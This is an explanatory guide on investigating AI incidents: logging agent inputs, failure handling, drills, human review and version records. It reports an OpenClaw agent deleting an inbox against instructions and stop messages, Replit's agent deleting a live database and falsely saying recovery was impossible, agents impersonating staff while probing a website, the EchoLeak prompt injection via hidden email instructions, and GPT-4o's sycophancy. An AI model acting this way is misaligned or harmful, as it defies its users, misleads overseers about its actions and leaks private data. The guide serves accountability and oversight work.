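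Knowing which organisation to ask did not seem to make a response much more likely. One organisation was both developer and deployer in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Richards and colleagues also saw tentative signs that organisations get better answers than individuals. Microsoft wrote a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages to users, but opened an investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation. These patterns are only suggestive because there were just 48 incidents and the tags were unreliable, but the shortage of official explanations is much clearer.

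A larger study appears at first to contradict this. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database and two other collections, with a single news article representing each entry. They used a language model to extract any action the article reported, and classified 6,893 entries. An existing list of ways to reduce AI risk did not cover everything they found, so they added four categories: corrections and restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. Depending on the collection, 77% to 81% of the classified entries contained at least one response in the new categories.

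Richards and colleagues looked for explanations from the company responsible, while Popchanovska and colleagues counted responses from anyone, including lawsuits, regulators' restrictions and flat denials. Popchanovska and colleagues also relied on what the article reported, so a promised repair counts as a response even if the company never carried it out, and one article will often leave out what happened later. Together, the studies suggest that news coverage often includes some reaction to an incident but very rarely the deployer's own account of what went wrong.

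### Two accounts of the same event

Sometimes the organisation affected by an incident also publishes an account. In October 2026, AI agents in an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs targeted the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Both published accounts. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three separate events, in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff, and says that nobody accessed private data.

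Evaluators and website owners should first compare how many events they recorded. If an evaluator reports one event and the website's owner recorded three, the evaluator either missed two or used a counting rule that grouped them together, and it should say which. They should compare the times next, since each side can match them to its own records.

The two sides can also answer different questions. A website's owner can check its server records for requests that the evaluator never noticed, so Epoch AI is better placed than Trajectory Labs to say whether anyone reached private data. But server records do not show what instructions the agents had received or whether they took the site for part of a simulation, so an investigator also needs the transcripts from whoever ran the agents. Agreement between the accounts is stronger evidence when each organisation wrote down its times and numbers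 before seeing the other's.

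## Questions about inputs

Like a website's server records, a log that covers only a system's actions doesn't show what the system was responding to.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer. According to a post that Willison quotes, she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway and continued despite three messages telling it to stop. Fortune (2026) reports that she had to run to the computer to halt it, and that it deleted her entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* lists only an attempt to delete emails.

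Someone who read only a log of the agent's commands would think it had disobeyed. Yue's explanation is that her real inbox was much larger than the test inbox she had used for weeks, so the software "compacted" the conversation, replacing older text with a shorter summary to save space, and the summary left out her instruction. If she is right, the model no longer had the instruction when it began deleting, and the fix is to stop the software from dropping such instructions. But compaction can't fully account for what happened, because she sent the stop messages after the deleting had begun. To explain those, somebody would need to know whether and when each message reached the model.

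Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she thought she might have missed one and had not worked out whether she had. Although she owned the computer, wrote the instructions and had every reason to find out, she could not say for certain what the agent had received.

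### What an agent receives

At each step, the scaffolding assembles a text, called the context, and sends it to the model. The context has a limited length and can contain material from several sources. The record should cover each source.

| Input | What to record | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The exact wording in force at the time | Staff send today's wording, which somebody edited after the complaint. |
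| User prompt | Every message and attachment, and when each reached the model | Nobody can tell whether "stop" arrived before or after the next action. |
| Retrieved documents | The passages that the model received, and the version of the page they came from | The page has changed since, or the model received only half of it. |
| Tool results | The data or error message that came back | An empty reply could mean that the customer has no orders or that the lookup failed. |
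| Stored memory | The entries that the software loaded, and who or what wrote them | The agent has rewritten its memory since the event. |
| Text removed to fit the limit | What the software cut, and any summary that replaced it | The transcript contains an instruction that the model no longer had. |

The last row is the easiest to overlook. An outsider who asks for "the whole conversation" may receive text that the model did not, and will then wonder why the model ignored it.

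In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) looked at how much of this an investigator could recover from OpenClaw. They installed it on a virtual machine, carried out a series of actions, copied the disk after each one and compared the copies to see which files had changed. The transcripts contained the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the results. But OpenClaw does not permanently store the context it assembles for the model. It sometimes keeps a report listing which memory files went into the system prompt, but the report may describe only the latest state.

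An investigator can approximately reconstruct the agent's memory on a given day from the transcript, which marks where compaction took place and records what the agent read from its files and wrote to them. The reconstruction misses any change a person made directly to a file, as Yue seems to have done when removing the "be proactive" instructions. Gruber and Hilgert studied one version of one program, so other agents may keep more or less information.

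### What an activity log should contain

An activity log, as Ezell and colleagues define it, records all of an agent's inputs and outputs. They want it to include:

- system prompts and user prompts
- information from outside, such as web pages
- logs from each part of the scaffolding
- the model's written reasoning
- the model's responses and actions
- metadata, such as times, locations, anonymised user and session identifiers, and identifiers for the model or component.

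They call for a log of each component because text can change as it passes between components. Suppose the shop's search software finds the full returns policy but the scaffolding cuts off the last paragraph. An investigator who has both the search log and the log of the model's input can see where the paragraph was lost. With only the search log, she would wrongly conclude that the model had received the paragraph and ignored it.

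Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep tool details that the activity log may not contain. These include the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it (the contents of a shopping cart, for example), any errors and their causes, and how the agent got access to the tool. For example, the log of an agent that works through a web browser may consist of screen snapshots, which may not show whether somebody agreed to a website's data-collection policy in an earlier session.

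The company that runs a tool may have its own log of what the agent requested and what the tool returned. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests that both the agent's deployer and the tool's operator keep logs, since the deployer's may show more about how the tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, and the operator's may show more about the effects of the tool itself. Having both logs also lets an outsider compare them.

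They also point out that a deployer can in principle see every input, because it runs the system, but may choose not to store inputs in order to respect users' privacy. So when a deployer says "we don't know what it received", it will often mean "we didn't keep it". This may be perfectly legitimate, but the deployer should say which it means.

A more recent proposal adds to the list for cases in which somebody attacks an agent. For Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, two editors drew on the views of 23 experts from universities and industry. Their main additions concern things that change while the agent runs:

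- **Memory:** every read and every write, so that an investigator can find an entry that an attacker planted.
- **External data:** where each item came from and which version it was. If there is no version number, or if the agent itself can alter the data, the log needs a full copy.
- **Delegation:** which person or agent started the task, who passed it on to whom, and with whose permissions each agent acted.
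- **Other agents:** which ones took part, and every message between them.

They also want deployers to save as much of the full context as possible in a tamper-resistant form, because an attacker's text may be present only before or during a run and be gone by the time anyone examines the computer. This takes up a lot of space, and they leave open how to store it efficiently. The list is based on expert judgement rather than a trial with real incidents, so some items may prove less useful than others.

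Even a log that contains every input may not show which one the agent relied on. Some agents cite their sources, but *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a citation is of little use without a record of what it refers to. The paper examines 64 cases from saved runs in which agents did tasks for a simulated bank, with instructions to list the identifiers of the inputs behind each action. In one case, an agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it and cited "in-3". The log includes the bill with that account number, but a reader can't tell whether "in-3" refers to the bill unless somebody also kept the table that links identifiers to documents.

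The researchers gave the logs to two language models and asked them to identify the sources. In 28 cases the evidence was insufficient without the table, but one of the models, Sonnet, named a source anyway in 26 of them. Its answer matched the full record in 22 of those 26 cases, but it was guessing. With the table, both models gave more answers that the evidence supported. An investigator should therefore ask for the table along with the log, particularly if an AI system will read the log for her. A citation shows what the agent listed, which may differ from what influenced it.

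### Systems that score or classify records

Many systems have no conversation to log. Suppose the shoe shop also lets customers pay in instalments, and a model estimates each applicant's risk of not paying. Its input is a row of fields, such as monthly income and the number of recent credit enquiries. A rejected applicant should ask for the row, and then ask about each field.

She should start with where the field came from. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives a good example of an accurate field that misleads. A model treats anyone with more than two credit enquiries in two months as high risk. A new lender then enters the market and checks every potential customer's credit for its own marketing. Each of them gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

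Missing and outdated values need separate answers. If the income field was blank, the software may have filled it with a zero, an average or a code for "unknown", and a zero would make a well-paid customer appear to have no income. The shop should be able to show both the original blank and the value the model received. It should also give the date of each field, because an income figure may be out of date if the customer has since changed jobs.

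The customer should also ask whether the shop had tested the model on people like her. If everyone in the test data was between 25 and 65, the results are weak evidence of how well the model works for a 19-year-old. This problem can be hard to see in credit models because they usually sort values into groups, or bins. An income of $5,000 a month and one of $50,000 may both fall into the "above $4,000" bin and get the same score, even if nobody in the test data earned more than $8,000. She should therefore ask for the raw value as well as the bin.

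Finally, the applicants as a whole may have changed since the shop built the model. Banks commonly check for this with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of people in each bin then and now:

PSI = sum over all bins of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Here "expected" means the share when the developers built the model, "actual" means the share today, and ln is the natural logarithm. The two factors are both positive if a bin's share has grown and both negative if it has shrunk. Their product is therefore positive in either case, so growth in one bin can't cancel out shrinkage in another.

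| Monthly income | Expected | Actual | Actual − expected | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $2,000 | 50% | 30% | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| $2,000 to $4,000 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above $4,000 | 20% | 40% | +0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | **0.241** |

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The shop's 0.24 counts as a small change, even though the share of applicants in the top bin has doubled. If one more percentage point had moved from the bottom bin to the top, the index would have been about 0.27, a substantial change. An outsider should ask for the shares themselves, which are easier to understand. She can also add up the smaller of the two shares in each bin, as du Pisanie and colleagues suggest. Here that gives 30 + 30 + 20,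 so the two populations overlap by 80%.

The index can't distinguish a real change in the applicants from a change in measurement, so the new lender's marketing checks would raise it just as a recession might. It also doesn't show whether the model's predictions have got worse, which the shop can only learn by waiting to see who pays.

The rule of thumb also ignores sample size. With only 20 applicants and three bins like these, chance alone would push the index above 0.1 roughly a third of the time. Ordinary statistical tests can be too sensitive in large samples. Du Pisanie and colleagues show that with a sample of 100,000, a test can flag a shift from 50% to 50.5% men, which hardly any lender would care about. The index is also infinite if a bin is empty in one period but not in the other.

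A deployer can also get a low number by choosing a particular baseline. If it compares each month with the month before, the number may never reach 0.1 during a slow drift, even if the applicants after three years are very different from those in the original data. The outsider should ask which period the "expected" shares come from and who chose the bins.

A customer who was refused can learn very little about her own case from even a perfect population stability index, because her recorded income may be wrong while the population is completely stable.

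### When training data matters

An investigator of a single event can usually check the inputs first and turn to the training data only if they don't explain the output. If thirty days had been the figure in the shop's prompt, policy page and memory, and the assistant had still promised sixty, the number must have come from somewhere else, and the model's training would be one place to look. Training data also matters when the complaint is about the data itself. For example, Ezell and colleagues mention that the New York Times found an OpenAI model could reproduce many of the newspaper's copyrighted articles.

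Anyone asking about inputs should request the data lineage record, which documents where the training data came from, how the developers transformed it and who handled it. Gomez and colleagues suggest that an auditor test this record by tracing a worrying output back to the source content. They also suggest using filtering logs, which list what the developers removed, under which rules and in what volume, to check whether the filters caught known kinds of harmful content. A deployer that bought its model from a provider will rarely have either record, so it will have to pass the question on to the provider.

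Lineage can show that a particular text was in the training data, but this doesn't prove that the text caused the output. For a model that scores applicants, lineage can also show whose data produced the "expected" shares.

### What the public could learn about EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers at Aim Labs found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to reveal private information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem and said that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. By that account, EchoLeak was a hazard rather than an incident under the OECD's definitions.

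GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the official public vulnerability record, describes the problem in one sentence and has only a dash in the field for the affected version. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. A US government assessment from June 2025 lists exploitation as "none", but the entry does not show which records anyone searched to establish this, or how far back.

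Ezell and colleagues examined which questions the public information left unanswered. Outsiders could learn that a malicious email had entered Copilot's context, but not much about which emails would have worked. The model might have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or it might have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Copilot's filters caught neither the email nor the disclosure, and the public could not tell why because the filters' design was not public. Outsiders also could not judge whether the fix was adequate.

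To settle these points, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's outputs, the model's written reasoning, and documentation of the defences before and after the fix. Publishing some of this would help attackers, but Microsoft could show all of it to an investigator in confidence.

### "What did the system see?"

Suppose the customer with the boots asks the shop this question. A weak answer would be, "The assistant had access to your messages, your order history and our returns policy." This describes only what the assistant could have received if everything had worked.

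An adequate answer would go more like this:

> "At 14:32 on 3 March, the model received the 12 January version of our system prompt and all three of your messages in full. Our search software supplied the page titled 'Winter returns', last edited on 1 November, which allows sixty days for returns. The order lookup timed out, so the model received an error message and no purchase date. The software did not cut any text to save space. It also loaded stored memory from your earlier visits, but we did not keep a copy of that memory. We attach the log entries, the prompt, the page as it was that day, and a table showing which document each identifier refers to."

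Because the memory is missing, the winter page may not be the only possible explanation. A note from an earlier visit could have contained a promise of a longer returns period for this customer. But 41 other customers received the same promise, and they probably didn't all have such a note.

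## Questions about failure handling

When the shop's order lookup timed out, the assistant promised the customer a refund. It could instead have told her that it couldn't see her order, or passed her to a member of staff. Outsiders should ask what the system and the people around it do from the first sign of trouble until somebody can show that the repair works.

| Stage | Question for the shop | Adequate evidence |
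|---|---|---|
| Detection | What should have flagged the wrong promise, and did it? | The alert or complaint, its time, and the name of the person who read it |
| Fallback | What does the assistant do when a lookup fails? | Log entries for past failed lookups, with the replies that customers received |
| Handover | When does a person take over, and what does that person see? | Transferred conversations and waiting times, including nights and weekends |
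| Containment | Who can stop the assistant, and how? | The log of the last time somebody stopped it, with the time it took |
| Safe state | What did staff check before they switched it back on? | The results of the checks, and the name of whoever approved the restart |
| Notice | Whom did the shop tell, and when? | Dated copies of the messages, compared with the list of people affected |
| Correction | What did the shop change, and what did it do for the customers? | The dated change and the refunds |
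| Proof | How does the shop know that the repair works? | The original question, asked again, and a search of later conversations |

A fallback can hide the failure that triggered it. The generic advice from Ezell and colleagues' customer-support agent, for example, probably looked fine to anyone who read it. A useful question is therefore how often the fallback ran last month. Unless someone keeps count, no one will notice when it runs all day.

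Containment is easier if staff have decided in advance what they can switch off. Saul (2026), who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents, recommends drawing up a decision tree beforehand. It should cover what the company can isolate without breaking its service, and the consequences of doing nothing. The shop might be able to block answers about returns and leave the rest of the assistant running. Staff should also be able to stop a system without the model's cooperation. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent kept deleting emails after three messages telling it to stop.

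Companies can easily overestimate the evidence that a repair worked. The shop's assistant made 42 wrong promises in 52,000 conversations, or about one in 1,200. Suppose staff remove the outdated page, review 400 random conversations and find no wrong promises. If the repair had done nothing, they would have had about a 72% chance of finding none. They would need to review roughly 3,700 conversations to reduce that chance to 5%. It would be much quicker to ask the assistant the original question many times and to search later conversations for mentions of late returns.

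### What Replit's agent said about recovery

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change.

The agent then misinformed Lemkin about getting the data back. In a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database, but the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) differs slightly, saying that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but the agent was wrong in both accounts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

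Some reporters believed the agent's claim that the deletion was irreversible. Analytics India Magazine stated it as fact and added that the AI's own logs confirmed it. If those logs were the agent's own messages, they were not independent evidence.

The agent also confessed to a "catastrophic error in judgment" and to having "panicked". People tend to trust confessions because few of us invent things that damage us, but that reason doesn't apply to a language model, which has no job or reputation to lose. Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted the data, but the agent was wrong that the data was gone for good. There may be no way to check whether it had "panicked".

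Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options it had. A better description of the rollback feature would help only in the second case. In either case, he needed to confirm the answer without relying on the agent, by checking the database's own records, asking an engineer who ran the backups, or trying to restore a copy. If he had taken the agent's word, he might have rebuilt by hand data that he could have restored.

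Masad announced several changes, including automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation is the most reassuring, because it should hold even if an agent ignores its instructions. But an announcement belongs in the "correction" row of the table above. Somebody would have to let an agent in development try to delete a live database, and record that the attempt failed, to fill the "proof" row.

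### Why a drill is better evidence than a plan

A written failure plan shows only what an organization intends to do. It may name an engineer who has left or rely on a switch that nobody has tested. A drill can reveal both problems. A real incident is usually stronger evidence, because staff can't prepare for it and the consequences are real, but it tests only the kind of failure that occurred.

A useful drill record gives the date, the scenario, who took part, whether they knew about it beforehand, how long each step took, what went wrong and what the company changed afterwards. If nothing went wrong, the drill may have been too easy. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, includes some harder scenarios in its self-check for companies. It asks whether they have rehearsed two or more serious incidents in the same week, and whether their plan covers a vendor's internal test breaking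 into their systems. The failures in Irregular's tests make the second scenario plausible.

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) helps to identify one common kind of evasive answer. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It separates three activities that people often confuse:

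- Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event.
- Incident response is the work of containing the event and recovering from it while it is happening.

The Forum warns that a duty to report incidents doesn't give anyone the capacity to respond to them. So a company that is asked how it responds to incidents, and describes only how it reports them, has not answered the question. The Forum also says that organisations with tested procedures for escalating problems to someone with more authority are better placed than those that improvise. This is plausible, but the Forum gives no data for it.

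The US government's advice also includes drills. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is joint guidance from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes the document as voluntary and as the most detailed federal cybersecurity guidance so far on securing the closed environments where developers test models.

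The agencies set out ten practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and secure the monitors themselves |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
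| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; inform the public |

Some of the agencies' detailed advice suggests questions for a deployer. The agencies want drills to cover detection, response, recovery and reporting, so an outsider can ask which of the four the last drill left out. They also want a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents, and they want developers to test their controls before relying on them. The agencies also call for root-cause analysis and after-action reports, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

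The guidance covers only some failures. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator has set. The Replit deletion seems to fit, but the wrong promise about the boots doesn't, because the assistant was only repeating an outdated page. An attack in which a stranger's hidden instructions cause the agent's actions doesn't fit either. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and say only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers. NSA (2026), however, urged all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices in its press release. The release also describes control incidents as actions with real-world impacts, whereas the guidance includes them whether or not they affect anyone outside the organisation. A company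 that follows the release could therefore fail to count an incident in which an agent escaped its limits but did no damage.

Similar expectations already exist for companies that sell cloud services to US government agencies. FedRAMP's *Incident Response* (2026), part of the rules for approving those services, includes after-action reports and continuing review of whether documented procedures work. An outsider can ask for the most recent after-action report.

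A deployer should also include the provider in its drill, since each may expect the other to act. After a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

### When the clock starts

Three measures show how fast a company handled a failure, and all three depend on when the measurement starts. Time to detect ends when somebody at the company knows about the failure, time to contain ends when the failure stops causing new harm, and time to notify ends when the company tells the people affected.

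In the case of the boots, the customer paid for postage on 5 March, and the shop read her complaint on 12 March. The web team removed the outdated page on 14 March, and the shop wrote to the other 41 customers on 20 March.

| Measure | Clock starts at first known harm (5 March) | Clock starts at first alert (12 March) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 7 days | 0 days |
| Time to contain | 9 days | 2 days |
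| Time to notify | 15 days | 8 days |

The shop could truthfully report that it contained the problem in two days or in nine, depending on when it starts counting. Counting from the complaint is reasonable for judging how staff reacted to it, but useless for judging the monitoring, because the time to detect will be zero whenever somebody reads the first alert promptly, even if the failure went unnoticed for a year.

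The earlier start also has a weakness, because the shop doesn't know whether any of the other 41 customers paid for postage. If one of them paid on 6 February, the figures in the middle column become 34, 36 and 42 days. A company that never looks for earlier victims will therefore seem faster than one that does. Outsiders should ask for the dates and calculate the intervals themselves.

They should also ask what the company means by "contain". Removing the page stopped new promises, but until 20 March any of the 41 could still have relied on an old promise and posted their shoes back. If containment means ending that risk, it took 15 days from the first known harm.

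One of Anthropic's incidents shows how much the starting point for measuring a notification delay can matter. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic's model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the company told the police in early October. The delay was at most a few weeks measured from detection, but more than two months measured from the tip. The police complained about the longer delay, which is understandable because they had received the false tip.

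Faster notice can be less accurate. The Frontier Model Forum argues that deadlines for reports to authorities shouldn't assume that a company has already found the root cause, because the company would then either send unreliable reports or face an unrealistic burden. The Forum's members would have to meet those deadlines, so they have an interest in longer ones. The argument is still sound, but it doesn't justify silence while the company investigates. On 14 March the shop could have told the 41 customers not to rely on the promise, without yet knowing why the winter page was still in its files.

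### Three questions from a recruitment toolkit

Recruitment systems need more formal answers, because a failure can keep somebody from getting a job. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff at an Italian bank to turn the AI Act's technical requirements into 488 guiding questions. The questions are for a company building a system that uses another company's language model to score CVs and rank applicants, though an employer using such a system could put most of them to its supplier. Three of the questions on errors, faults and redundancy (spare capacity or copies that take over when something fails) are particularly useful.

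**What are the acceptable average times to failure and to repair, and who is accountable for them?** A good reply gives both targets, the actual results and the name of the person accountable. It should also define failure. If only crashes count, a system could rank applicants wrongly for a month without recording a failure. Individual repair times also matter, because an average can hide a very long repair. If nine repairs took one hour each and a tenth took 71 hours, the average is eight hours.

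**Which errors in third-party systems could cause errors in yours?** Punzi and colleagues also ask whether the builder has tested for each event, how it would detect one and what it would do next. Their examples are outages and model updates, which the builder should address separately. During an outage, applications might wait in a queue for a recruiter, and the builder should be able to show that none received a score of zero by default. An update is harder to notice because it may produce no error message. The builder could score the same 200 test CVs every morning and investigate if the ranking changes. It should be able to show the results from the day of the last update.

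**How often do you make backups, and how do you check that you can restore them?** "Every night" answers only the first question. A good reply might be that a named engineer restored the 4 October backup to a separate machine in 50 minutes, and that the number of records matched. An answer like that would have been useful to Lemkin before July 2025.

Another question in the toolkit is about cases that a system processed before someone stopped it because of a malfunction. For a recruiter, these include applicants whom the faulty system ranked too low for anyone to read their CVs. Repairing the system doesn't help them unless someone rescores their applications.

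Punzi and colleagues provide sample evidence for a few questions but no model answers, and they leave empirical evaluation for later work. They label the part on redundancy "Not Legally Binding", so the AI Act doesn't strictly require backups, but an outsider can still reasonably ask about them.

### Is human review enough?

A deployer may answer all these questions by saying that a person checks the output. This can be a good safeguard, because a person may notice that a promise is absurd, call the customer and take responsibility for the decision. But human review is sufficient only if the reviewers catch enough of the errors.

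Suppose the shop requires staff to approve every reply and sends 1,000 replies a day. Somebody who clicks "approve" 200 times in a four-hour afternoon spends an average of 72 seconds on each reply. At that speed, 1,000 replies take 20 hours, so the shop needs at least three people working eight-hour shifts. One person working eight hours without breaks would have about 29 seconds per reply to read the conversation and check the policy.

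More time or a second reviewer won't help if every reviewer relies on the same faulty information as the system. Anyone who checked the promise about the boots against the winter returns page would have approved it.

Deployers sometimes offer the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, as evidence. A low rate is ambiguous, because it could mean that the system is nearly always right or that the reviewers approve everything. Even identical rates can conceal very different performance. Imagine two teams that each review 10,000 replies, of which 200 are wrong:

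| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies changed | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong replies among those changed | 100 | 10 |
| Share of wrong replies caught | 50% | 5% |

In practice, the shop won't know that 200 replies are wrong. It can estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch by secretly adding known errors to their queue, while making sure those replies never reach customers. If the reviewers catch 60 of 100, the true share for errors of that kind is probably between about 50% and 70%. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the shop should base them on past failures.

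To support the claim that human review is enough, a deployer would need to show how many cases reviewers handle per hour, how long they spend on each, and what share of planted errors they catch early and late in a shift. It would also need to show that the errors they miss are rare or minor enough for the stakes. Punzi and colleagues ask related questions, including how the builder logs overrides and what it does about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Their toolkit is a list of questions, so it has no figures on how reviewers perform.

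Finally, an outsider should ask whether the system can act without approval. Lemkin had a file with instructions for Replit's agent to make no more changes "without explicit permission", but the agent made one anyway. Human review works as a safeguard only if the software blocks the action until a person approves it. The deployer can demonstrate this by having the system attempt an unapproved action and showing the log entry of the software's refusal.

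## Questions about model versions

When a deployer shows that its software blocks unapproved actions, the result holds only for the version it tested. An outsider therefore needs to know which version was running during an incident, which one the deployer or auditor had tested, and what changed between the two.

### Why a product name is not a version

Some model names are pointers that a provider can redirect to new weights with each update. For example, OpenAI's "chatgpt-4o-latest" pointed to whichever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using at the time, while "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" refers to a fixed snapshot. ChatGPT users saw only the name "GPT-4o". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates under that name in about a year, so the name covered at least six models.

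A service can also choose a model separately for each request. It might send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that it might also move requests to a less busy variant when the requested one is overloaded. Two customers who ask the same question in the same minute may then get answers from different models.

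Even a fixed snapshot can behave differently if the software around it changes. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| In service | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. | Users found the agent less intelligent. |
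| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. | The agent became forgetful and repetitive. |
| 16 to 20 April | A new line in the system prompt limited final answers to 100 words, unless the task required more. | One test later showed a 3% drop in performance. |

None of this affected the API, which developers use to send requests to the model from their own software. An evaluator who tested the model through the API on 1 April would have found nothing wrong, although two of the changes were then active in Claude Code. Anthropic's staff and tests did not reproduce the problems at first either. The company now wants more staff to use the exact public build of Claude Code instead of the version for testing new features.

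### What a version record should contain

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which model version was serving that customer's channel, which prompt templates and settings were active, how widely it had released that version, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. They say that in many organisations this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

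One proposal is to record each change as a dated event in a single log. Approvals and exceptions go into the same log, with the name of the person responsible, the reason and any conditions. A small software library was written to show that this is feasible, but it hasn't been tried in a real investigation.

For the shoe shop, the record for the version that promised the refund might look like this:

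| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | Website assistant 57 |
| Model | The provider's snapshot of 18 November, with the hash of its weights |
| System prompt | Version of 12 January, full text attached |
| Scaffolding | Release 4.2 |
| Settings | Temperature (how much the wording varies) 0.3; reasoning effort low |
| Filters | Card-number filter 1.0 |
| Data index | Built on 2 February; includes "Winter returns", last edited on 1 November |
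| Tools | Order lookup 2.8 |
| In service | 12 February, 09:00, to 14 March, 16:20 |
| Share of traffic | All website conversations until 1 March, then 90%, with version 58 handling the rest |
| Change and reason | Added the card-number filter after a reply repeated a customer's card number |
| Approval and rollback | The head of web services approved the change on 11 February. The engineer on duty can restore version 56. |

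A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing even one of the model's weights would change the code, so two parties can confirm that they mean the same model without exchanging it. If the shop only rents access to the model, it can't compute the hash and has to ask the provider.

The share of traffic matters because the shop was running two versions on 3 March. The time of the reply isn't enough to identify which version produced it, so the activity log needs to record the system version for each reply.

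### Three changes under unchanged names

OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o more flattering on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, a user of "GPT-4o" could have used the old model, the new model, the new model with a different prompt, and the old model again.

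A good question for OpenAI would have been, "What did you change in the model on 24 April, and did anyone have doubts before the release?" OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised better training and system prompts. The second, on 2 May, answered both parts. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. It believed that these had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other tests and a trial with users looked good, though none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

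OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't announced the update and that its release notes had too little detail about the changes. With better notes, outsiders would have known where to look, but not which change was responsible. OpenAI offered its own explanation only as an early assessment.

For Grok, an outsider should have asked how the system prompt of 14 May 2025 differed from the previous day's and who had approved the change. In a post quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, xAI said that someone made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process. Neowin notes that xAI did not say who made it. According to The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus...* (2025), the company had also blamed its staff in February,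 when Grok had instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

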